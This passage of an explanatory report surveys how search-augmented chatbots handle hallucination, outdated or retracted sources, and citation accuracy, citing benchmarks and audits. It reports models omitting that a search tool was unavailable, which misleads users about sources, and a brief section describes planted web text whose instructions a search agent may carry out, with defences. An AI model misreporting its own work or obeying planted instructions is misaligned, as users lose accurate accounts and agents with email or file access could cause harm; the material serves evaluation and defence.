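| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% |

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 43 points higher in the second column than in the first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than one point higher, but these differences don't reliably measure how much search helped, because the two tests use different questions, selected in different ways. For the closed-book test, the researchers kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed. For the search test, they removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching and, for one group of questions, also those it could answer with a standard search. Removing these questions may have made the search test harder for Gemini models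 of that generation than for their competitors.

The paper does contain one comparison on the same questions. The largest group of search questions replaces a name with a description, so "John Lennon" might become "Yoko Ono's spouse". Gemini models available at the time answered 30% of these correctly without search and 38% with it. This gain is much smaller than the columns suggest for most models, but it comes from older models and from the questions before the last filter was applied.

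The grounding column is better evidence that the two standards measure different things. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points closed-book and by 20 points with search, while the grounding score fell by 5. The margins of error are about 2 points each, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI's o3 answered three-quarters of the search questions correctly, yet only about a third of its long responses passed the grounding test. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a single ungrounded claim fails a long response, while a search question needs only one right fact. But the scoring can't explain why o3 scored 33 points lower than GPT-5 on grounding with the same documents, when the two models differed by only 3 points in search accuracy. A developer who needed summaries of contracts would miss most of that difference by comparing the models on search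 accuracy.

Accuracy scores also count declined questions the same as wrong answers. On the search test, Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer 16.9% of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4%. Gemini's accuracy was more than 10 points higher, but it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, compared with about 10% for Opus 4.5.

### What developers report about newer models

HalluHard and FACTS tested models from 2025. Developers publish factuality results for 2026 models in system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes results on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, which models answer from memory. Because Opus 5 abstained less than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, it gave more right and more wrong answers, with accuracy 11% higher and a hallucination rate 6% higher.

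The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 50% for Opus 5. This rate leaves out correct answers, so it doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers were wrong. Anthropic's own score for Opus 5, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.49. If both figures described the same set of answers, about 66% would be right, 17% wrong and 17% refusals.

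OpenAI checks answers against facts about the world rather than against documents, using real ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Its card of 3 September 2026 reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the error a user had flagged. Because the conversations come from users of earlier models, they over-represent questions that those models got wrong. A new model with just as many weaknesses in other areas could therefore look better on this test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), complained that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

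Unlike HalluHard, neither card compares hallucination results on the same questions with and without search, but both include tests related to groundedness. Anthropic's automated audit scores "input hallucination", in which a model misrepresents a file, the output of a tool or something the user wrote earlier. A search agent that misreports a web page would make this kind of error.

OpenAI also gave its models tasks that would normally require a search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final message omitted that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's messages omitted this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. An answer written without the search tool may still be correct, but a user who believes the system searched will assume that a source supports it, when the model wrote it from memory.

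## Currency: new, outdated and tampered sources

A system can search, find a relevant page and follow it exactly, yet still give an answer that stopped being true last week. Whether an answer is current depends on four dates:

- the model's cutoff, when its training text ends
- the index date, when the search system last copied the source
- the source's date, when someone wrote the text
- the question's date, meaning the time the question is about

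CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a question on which such dates came apart. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it, including a version of ChatGPT with a cutoff of September 2024. Suppose that a chatbot with this cutoff had searched an index from the day before and found a profile of Maduro from late 2025:

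| Date | In this example |
|---|---|
| Model's cutoff | September 2024 |
| Source's date | Late 2025 |
| Index date | 2 January 2026 |
| Question's date | 3 January 2026 |

Nobody has made a mistake here. The profile was accurate when its author wrote it, the index is only a day old, and the model follows the passage. But if the answer is that Maduro is still in office, it is grounded and wrong. For a question about who governed Venezuela in 2024, the same profile would have supported a correct answer. (On the open web there is no single index date, because a search engine copies each page at a different time.)

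Knowing all four dates may still not be enough, because a source's date doesn't show how long its content stays valid. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, give the example of the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court ended it in June 2024. A textbook from 1990 stated the law correctly for 34 years, while one from May 2024 was out of date after about a month.

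### Replacing the whole index

The simplest way to update a store is to replace it. Lewis and colleagues tried this with their 2020 system, using Wikipedia indexes from December 2016 and December 2018. They listed 82 world leaders who changed between those dates and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?"

| Index | Correct for the 2016 leaders | Correct for the 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
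| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The model's weights were the same in all four tests, so the index caused the change. This is good evidence that developers can replace a system's knowledge of simple facts without retraining it. Izacard and colleagues later found a similar result with Atlas on a larger set of questions. The 12% is probably higher than the 4% because an encyclopedia from 2018 still mentions former leaders, while one from 2016 rarely mentions people who took office later.

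The experiment did not test the harder case, in which old and new pages compete, because Lewis and colleagues replaced the whole index at once. Most real stores accumulate documents. A firm adds this year's policy and forgets to remove last year's, and old pages stay on the web for decades. The questions were also easy in one respect, because Wikipedia's editors update the names of world leaders quickly. BART is a small model, so it presumably had only a weak memory of the old leaders that could interfere with the new text.

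### Six chatbots and the day's news

News is the hardest test of currency because the relevant pages may be only hours old. From 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on each day's news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: English (for the US and Canada), French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's daily articles into 25 five-option questions about details such as a figure, a place or the date of an event. All six chatbots answered the resulting 2,100 questions on the day of publication, using their own web search. Their knowledge cutoffs were all at least a year before the news.

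The last two columns below come from a smaller test, in English only, of questions that contained a false premise.

| Chatbot | All questions | Hindi questions | False premise: correct | False premise: noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
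| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | – | – |

The best scores in the first column are a big advance on those from RealTime QA, an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes. The best systems scored roughly 60% on that test in 2022 and in the low 80s by 2024. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 means little, since Gemini 3 Flash generated the questions and may have phrased them in ways that suited it.

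But users don't normally supply five possible answers. On one day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options. Average accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70–71% without them, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, about 13 for Grok 4 and about 22 for GPT-4o mini. If that day's losses were typical, the best chatbots would answer a little over 80% of such questions correctly in ordinary use.

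Switching off search lowered accuracy on the US and Canadian questions by 31 points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4, with the other chatbots in between. The chatbots still answered 51–61% of these questions correctly, although the articles had appeared long after their training cutoffs. Random guessing would give 20%, but a model can use background on an ongoing story to rule out some of the options.

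### News questions without answer options

*LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) shows how much less accurately models answer when they have no options to choose from. Its main test has 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. GPT-5.1 wrote each question from several articles on the same event, and one of the researchers checked it. Without internet access, nine models each answered between 3.5% and 21.5% of the questions correctly. Some of the correct answers were informed guesses. When asked which US agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, GPT-5.2 inferred that it was probably the CIA, given the agency's history of covert operations.

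With search, accuracy ranged from 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to 90% for GPT-5.2 using OpenAI's own search service. Model quality explains only part of this range. Zhang and colleagues built a search agent that worked with any model and allowed five searches and five page visits per question. GPT-5.2 scored 74% with this agent, 16 points less than with OpenAI's service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% with it but only 40% with Anthropic's official search tool. The researchers couldn't see inside the official tools or control how often they searched, so the cause is unknown. The 40% is also hard to reconcile with the 90.4% that Suzgun and colleagues measured for the same model using its own search, even allowing for the easier format of their test. A single score for "Claude with search" or "GPT with search" can therefore mislead.

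Some failures were formatting errors, and Kimi K2 Thinking made one in a search or browsing request on 44% of the questions. Raising the limit from one search to seven added between 4 and 64.5 points, and the researchers take this as a sign that the questions need several searches. But some of the largest gains came from models that had broken the output rules when the limit was low. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, however, fell from 82% with five searches to 67% with seven.

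Zhang and colleagues left out questions whose answers might change, so their test measures whether a model can find a new fact, but not whether it can tell that a new fact has replaced an old one.

### What goes wrong in news answers

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 wrong answers from the main test by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the chatbot had found no sufficiently relevant page. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a page on the same subject with different details. Misreading the right page accounted for only 3.3%. These shares are approximate, since all three models chose different causes in 9.4% of cases. But they agree with the results on BrowseComp-Plus, where GPT-4.1 answered nearly every question correctly once it had the right documents, so most of the possible improvement on news would come from better search.

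Errors classified as confused or outdated dates make up only 1.8% of the total. The researchers think the true share is larger, because a page with different details is often about a different date.

An answer could be counted as a related-source error without being false, because the test measured agreement with a single article. One question was about the average audience of the television series *Dawson's Creek*, which the BBC put at about six million. Grok 4 found the figures for each season, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million", which was marked wrong. Another question was about how much the US had collected in tariffs the previous year. The BBC's figure was $240 billion, but Gemini 3 Pro chose $320 billion, which two other outlets had reported. The 32.7% is therefore an upper estimate of how often a related source led a chatbot into a real error.

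The BBC is also an unusual source because its prominence on the web makes its stories easy to find, but it restricts the programs that AI companies use to copy pages. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none, so GPT-5 and Claude had to find the same details elsewhere. Some of Grok's advantage may therefore come from access to the pages that the questions were based on.

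### Why Hindi scored lower

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% in the other five languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, and the researchers attribute most of the gap to retrieval. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, describes a question about what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot answered 10% after finding an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%.

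Search helped least in Hindi, where turning it off lowered scores by as little as 15 points, for GPT-5.

Two features of the study may exaggerate the gap. BBC Hindi publishes more local news than the other services, and chatbots did worse on local news in every language. Comparing questions on the same topics reduced the gap but didn't close it. The researchers also sent all their queries from servers in the US, and search engines adapt results to the user's location, so a person asking from Delhi might get better results than the study found. Nobody has measured how much better.

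### Questions with a false premise

A user who half remembers a story may put an error in the question. To test how chatbots handle such errors, Suzgun and colleagues altered one detail in English questions from four of the days and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". They gave 100 of these questions to each of four chatbots. One question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, stated that all nine missing people had died and then asked about the six survivors. One option correctly described the nine victims, so a chatbot that matched the wording without checking who it applied to would choose it.

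The four chatbots had scored 88–96% on ordinary questions from the same days. On the altered questions they scored between 19% and 70%, where random guessing would give about 17%. Detecting the false premise and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Gemini 3 Pro flagged or corrected the false premise in 80% of cases but answered only 55% correctly. Grok 4 detected fewer of the false premises but had the highest accuracy, because its searches often found the true facts anyway.

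These figures don't show how often real users are misled, since the researchers chose alterations that would be easy to miss. They suggest that a high score on well-formed news questions is weak evidence of how well a chatbot handles questions that contain errors. The scoring was also strict. One question wrongly credited a figure to the Heritage Foundation, and a chatbot that gave the correct figure, 53%, was marked as failing.

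### Chatbots that could search but didn't

All the chatbots in the main news test had search available. In everyday use, automated routing determines whether a chatbot searches, because searching costs money and takes time. Companies don't disclose how this routing works.

When *Wired* asked about Maduro, ChatGPT replied that the capture hadn't happened. *Wired* called such answers expected behaviour for models whose training had ended before the capture. The Tow Center, the journalism research centre at Columbia University that wrote the CJR article, instead attributes the error to the decision about when to search. When it asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, two days after the capture, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time.

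The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't quite prove it. By 5 January there was far more coverage to find, and OpenAI could have adjusted the routing in the meantime. One question asked twice also can't show how common the problem is. But the cutoff alone can't explain the problem, because the cutoff was the same both times.

Perplexity, which advertises real-time search, gave a more misleading answer. Its chatbot said that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and suggested that reports of his capture probably came from misinformation. A company spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so devoted fewer resources to answering it.

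This kind of error is hard to avoid with a simple rule. A model following Mallen and colleagues' rule of searching only for little-known subjects would not have searched, because Maduro is well known. A subject's popularity predicts how well a model remembers facts about it, but not whether those facts have changed since its training cutoff. For news, a safer rule is to search whenever the answer could have changed after the cutoff, even if the model is confident.

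### Old and new versions in the same store

Unlike the index swap, *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) kept old articles and their replacements in the same store. It compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find sentences whose facts had changed, and generated 96,124 questions from the changes. It then tested three open models on a sample of 10,000 questions. The prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the most recent information.

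The table compares two kinds of prompt, each with three passages. One passage always contained the current answer. The other two were either both irrelevant, or one was irrelevant and one contained the outdated answer. In the remaining cases, the model abstained.

| Model | Two irrelevant: right | Two irrelevant: wrong | One outdated: right | One outdated: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 4.3% | 81.1% | 14.1% |
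| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 4.9% | 66.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 4.1% | 54.5% | 19.9% |

Retrieving an outdated document can be worse than retrieving nothing useful. Wrong answers became three to five times as common when an outdated passage replaced an irrelevant one. When the search returned only the outdated passage, the models tended to repeat it confidently, but they mostly abstained when they had no useful passage.

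The best order for the passages depended on the model. Llama 70B did best with the newest passage first, while Qwen did far better with it last. An operator who changes models may therefore have to change the order too.

Recognising which passage was outdated helped a lot. Llama 70B gave a wrong answer 4.2% of the time when it correctly identified both the current and the outdated passage, and 72.7% of the time when it identified neither. The models tested were small or older, and stronger ones would probably do better. Ouyang and colleagues also note that their outdated passages were unusually similar to the current ones because they came from earlier versions of the same articles. Outdated pages on the web vary more.

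### Outdated advice that overturns a right answer

An outdated document can also cause a model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly by itself. Ahmed and colleagues collected 317 reversals in official guidance: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the rules of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely prescribed beta-blockers after certain heart attacks, but later guidance narrowed that advice. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without retrieval, then added one outdated document and counted how often the answer became wrong.

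When the document was labelled only with its year, it overturned 30% of a small Llama model's medical answers and 37% of a small Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their own knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 changed 74 of the 83 medical answers it had originally got right. Software answers were overturned least often, at 17–35% under the instruction. Larger models were no safer overall.

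The results with the instruction shouldn't count purely as errors of judgement, since the models did what the prompt told them. But developers often write such instructions to keep a model from relying on outdated knowledge from training, and the same instruction makes it follow an outdated document just as readily. The same models used documents well, following up-to-date ones in 97–100% of trials, but they were bad at noticing when a document no longer applied.

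### Can dates solve the problem?

An obvious remedy is to rank newer documents higher, which similarity alone can't do. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. Both versions match a question about the limit almost equally well. In Ouyang and colleagues' document store, an ordinary word-matching search put a current document in the top five for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%.

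They therefore multiplied each document's score by a factor that falls with age. A common form, which statisticians call Gaussian, is

adjusted score = relevance × exp( −t² / 2σ² )

where t is the document's age and σ sets how quickly the score falls. With this kind of adjustment, outdated documents appeared in the top five for only 50% of questions, but current ones appeared for only 70%. The search lost 17 points of useful results and still returned something outdated half the time.

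Suppose, for example, that σ is 12 months. A firm's rules on sick leave are 24 months old, still in force and highly relevant, with a score of 0.9. A newsletter from last month mentions sick leave in passing and scores 0.4. The adjustment multiplies the first score by 0.135 and hardly changes the second, so the newsletter ranks first, with 0.40 against 0.12. The formula treats age as a sign that a document is outdated, but many old documents are still current. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) also notes that sorting everything by recency can sacrifice relevance. The systems it tests sort by the time a document entered the store, so if someone uploads last year's policy again today, it becomes the newest document.

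A single date for the whole document may also be too coarse. A handbook revised last week can contain a telephone number from five years ago. *NuggetIndex* (2026) therefore argues that a store should record validity for each fact.

Ahmed and colleagues tested how models use different kinds of dates. They took 50 reversals of advice for which official sources gave a clear end date, and showed four models the old document twice, with the question dated once while the advice was valid and once after it was replaced. When models had only the dates of the document and the question, their answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when a sentence gave the end date and in all 50 when a small table did. The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters improved much less.

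The dates of a 2015 guideline and a 2024 question don't show whether anyone changed the guideline in between. A model could work out the answer only if it already knew about the change, so the researchers are too harsh when they treat the poor results with dates alone as a failure to apply information the models had. The experiment does show that large models can use an end date when they get one.

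This suggests a better design than favouring new documents. The operator records when each version begins and ends, and the search returns only versions with

start ≤ question's date < end

If old policies are marked with end dates, an employee who asks about leave today gets the current policy, and one who asks what she could have taken last year gets the old one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that VersionRAG, a system that tracks document versions, answered 90% of questions correctly on its developers' test, compared with 58% for plain RAG. But someone has to supply the end dates. A firm can do that for its own policies, but authors on the web rarely mark their old pages as replaced.

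Incomplete dates still help somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker that combined relevance with recency on sets of one current and two outdated documents. The reranker reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Without dates the benefit was small, and false dates could push an outdated document to the top of the ranking.

Comparisons of these remedies also have to count abstentions. *When Old Facts Return* points out that a system can reduce its outdated answers just by refusing more questions. A developer who measured only outdated answers would mistake this drop for better handling of time.

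### Retracted papers

An outdated guideline was usually the best advice available when it was published. Journals, by contrast, retract papers that readers should never have relied on, usually because of serious errors or misconduct. In 2010, for example, *The Lancet* retracted a 1998 paper that had suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Recording that paper as valid until 2010 would be misleading, because its findings were just as unreliable before the retraction.

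Retrieval systems can easily miss a retraction. The journal publishes a notice and marks its own copy, but copies on other sites may carry no warning. Even if a document has a retraction label on its first page, the passage with the results may not include that label after the system splits the document into passages. Other papers may also repeat the finding, and these stay in the store after the operator removes the retracted paper.

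Operators of scientific stores can regularly check their documents against public lists of retractions, such as the Retraction Watch database. They should mark every passage of a retracted paper as retracted, so that the model receives the warning along with the text. Keeping the paper is less simple than deleting it, but a user might ask what it claimed or why the journal withdrew it. Given Ahmed and colleagues' results on withdrawn medical advice, models would likely also repeat retracted findings that aren't marked. Their test did not include retracted papers, so it can't show how often.

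### Planted text

Some people write or alter text so that AI systems will retrieve it. They may want to promote a product, damage a rival or spread propaganda. If the text contains a false claim, the model may repeat it and cite a real page for it. If it contains instructions, a search agent may carry them out as though its user had given them. An agent with access to email or private files could then do much more harm than a wrong answer would.

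A groundedness check won't catch a planted claim, because the passage does support the answer. Developers also can't simply train models to distrust surprising passages, because a model has to accept surprising text to report the news. Perplexity's answer about Maduro, for example, treated a true report as a likely fake.

The most dependable defences limit what enters the store. A firm can restrict who adds documents, record who added each one and review changes. A web search can favour publishers with a good record. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used a list of about 100 reputable news outlets to build their test. But a list of approved sites excludes honest sources that nobody has reviewed. If most of the approved sites publish in English, the list could worsen the problem with Hindi news.

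Requiring a second, independent source also helps, but many obscure or very recent facts have only one. The system then has to abstain or tell the user that it found no confirmation.

Automatic filters can flag far more legitimate documents than planted ones, because planted documents are rare. Suppose that 100 documents in a store of a million are planted, and that a filter catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the legitimate ones. It will flag 95 planted documents and 9,999 legitimate ones, so deleting everything it flags would remove about 100 legitimate documents for every planted one. Filters are therefore more useful for choosing which documents a person should review than for deleting them automatically.

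Developers can defend against planted instructions by training models to treat retrieved text as information and never as commands. This training does not work every time, so developers should also limit what an agent can do, which reduces the damage when a model follows a planted instruction. For example, an agent that reads the open web may not need access to private files, and it can ask the user before it sends a message or makes a payment.

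### What deleting a document achieves

When an operator finds a bad document, the natural response is to delete it. Deletion stops the retriever from returning that document, provided the operator also removes its passages from the index and any stored summaries of it. The same information can still reach the user from another copy or from the model's memory. If c is the chance that the search returns another copy, m is the chance that the model supplies the information from memory, and the two are independent, the chance that it still appears is

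1 − (1 − c)(1 − m)

With c = 0.2 and m = 0.3, this is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The calculation assumes independence, which is unlikely because a fact that appears on many pages is harder to delete everywhere, and Kandpal and colleagues found that models also remember such facts better.

The effect of removing a document from the store depends on whether the model was trained on it. A model from an outside developer has probably never trained on a firm's private contracts, so removing a contract from the store removes nearly all of the system's access to it. But the contents of a newspaper article that circulated for years before the training cutoff may be in the model's weights, and the operator of the store can't take them out.

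The evidence suggests that deleting documents from the store has a large but incomplete effect. After the 2020 index swap, Lewis and colleagues' system still named the 2016 leader for 12% of the offices, either from memory or from newer articles about the past. The search agents in *LiveBrowseComp* answered far fewer questions when their store lacked the supporting documents than from memory alone, though the prompts also differed between the two tests. So a model may be less likely to use its memory after a search finds nothing, but a developer could undo much of this effect by telling the model to guess.

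Deleting an outdated document can leave the user worse off. If a model learned last year's limit of 30 days during training, it may still answer "30 days" after the operator deletes the old policy without adding the new one. The user can then no longer open the old policy and see its date. For accuracy, it is better to add the current policy or keep a short notice that states when the old limit ended and what replaced it.

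An operator who deletes information to keep it from users, for example to protect someone's privacy, has to test the whole system afterwards, with search on and off. One failed attempt to retrieve the information is weak evidence that it is gone, since Calderon and colleagues found that models recall more of what they have stored when they can reason first. A fact that seems gone may therefore come back when a user words the question differently or gives the model more time to reason.

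## Citation support: whether the source says what the answer says

Most assistants now attach links to their sentences, but a link helps the reader only if the cited source supports the sentence, meaning that it states or clearly implies the same claim. Citation support is narrower than groundedness, because a system can ground a sentence in one retrieved passage and link to a different one.

### The attribution standard

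*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gave this standard its usual name, "attributable to identified sources". A sentence s meets the standard for a source P if an ordinary reader would agree with "According to P, s".

In the main example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25. Nobody can check "he was 25 years old" on its own, so the judge first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released." The cited Wikipedia passage gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the release (November 1968), but not his age. The claim still passes, because a reader can work out his age from the dates.

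Judges can disagree about how much background knowledge a reader may add to a source. For example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

Like groundedness, the standard does not test truth. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate judgement.

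### Four ways a citation can fail

The first three examples below come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. The last comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023).

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK believable links to pages that did not exist. |
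| The link is wrong | Gemini quoted a comedy segment from Radio France but linked to a video from the *Telegraph*. |
| The source is real but doesn't support the claim | Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal". The cited report doesn't contain this. |
| The source supports only part of the claim | A search engine wrote that the Webb telescope had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, and the Pillars of Creation. The cited CNN page covers only the Pillars. |

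A program can find many failures of the first two kinds by opening the link and comparing the page with the reference. (Publishers move pages and block automated visitors, so a dead link doesn't prove that the reference was invented.) Finding the other two kinds requires a person or another model to read the source. Partial support is easy to miss because the page is on the right subject and confirms part of the answer. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) found it to be the most common failure in 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, an older open model. The cited evidence fully supported 44.4% of the answers and partly supported 24.8%. It was irrelevant to 12.0% and contradicted 10.7%.

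### Citation recall and precision

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. It uses a network trained to judge whether one text implies another, and reports two measures:

- Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and that their cited passages, taken together, fully support.
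- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to a fully supported sentence. A citation doesn't count if it fails to support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations are enough without it.

Suppose a firm's assistant answers a question about parental leave in four sentences with five citations, A to E:

| Sentence | What the citations contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
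|---|---|---|---|
| New parents get 16 weeks of leave. | A confirms this. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| They must apply ten weeks ahead. | B confirms this. C is about sick leave. | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Both parents can take leave at once. | D confirms this. | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The firm pays full salary and keeps the job open. | E confirms only the salary. | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. The scores depend partly on where sentences end. If the assistant had split its last sentence into two and attached E to the claim about salary, both scores would be 4/5, even though the claims and sources would be the same.

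A system can do well on citation precision and badly on citation recall, or the reverse. An answer with ten sentences and one good citation has a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%. If the system attached the same ten passages to every sentence, and each sentence needed only one of them, recall would be 100% and precision 10%. High scores on both don't guarantee a useful answer. Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top search result and citing it.

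### Search engines in 2023

In an early audit of real products, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that wrote answers with citations, and 34 trained annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. The annotators also rated from 1 to 5 how useful each answer seemed.

| Search engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
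| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat accounts for much of the low average recall, which would be 65.0% without it. One score isn't enough to judge a system. For example, about nine in ten of Bing Chat's citations supported the sentences they were attached to, but about four in ten of its sentences lacked full support.

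The engines with the most precise citations seemed the least useful (a correlation of −0.96). Four engines are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An engine that copies from its sources will cite them accurately even when the copied text doesn't answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution.

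### Audits of news citations

The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* tested in February 2025 whether eight search tools could identify the source of a quotation. Researchers gave the tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

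The researchers checked all 1,600 responses by hand and found more than 60% of them wrong. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers, so a tool may have had no authorised way to read the article, but it could still have declined to answer.

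This task is harder than citing a page the system has just read, and people rarely ask for it. The 60% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often links fail in ordinary answers.

The EBU and BBC study comes closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, and their journalists rated 2,709 responses. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the responses. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 18%.

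Gemini provided no link to a specific page in 42% of its responses. In 54%, it made incorrect or uncheckable statements about its sources, typically by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of responses. Each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible. Gemini may have complied by naming the broadcaster, which would make its rate higher than in everyday use.

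The 31% also reflects judgements that a recall or precision score would leave out. Journalists objected to satire, company publicity and forum posts as sources, even where the assistant reported them accurately. But a minor citation error in a response might not be rated "significant". The journalists also knew which assistant had written each response, and were often judging how it had treated their own employer.

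### Medical references

A medical citation can be accurate and still mislead. *When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. For example, a trial in adults may support a claim about a drug's dose but not show how to treat a child. The article also describes SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of medical answers, in which answers with valid links were not always fully supported by their sources, even when the model used retrieval.

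Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) describes a newer study of references in longer texts. Shin and colleagues had three models write 270 reviews of cardiology topics with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed, the main database of medical papers. They found problems with 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 29.6% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's.

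Completely invented references made up only 0.6% of the problems. In 77% of the problems, the model gave a valid PubMed identifier that belonged to a different article. A mismatched identifier is a wrong link, though Yesil Science describes the trend as real papers being cited for claims they never made. A reference with the right identifier can still fail to support its sentence, so the full failure rate is probably higher than these figures.

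### Search agents: good links, missing support

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested those failures separately. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on research questions. A program extracted each sentence with its citations and opened the links. A language model then judged whether the cited page was on the right topic and whether it supported the sentence. The paper calls the score for support "factual accuracy", but it measures only citation support, because the judge compared each sentence only with the cited page.

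| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
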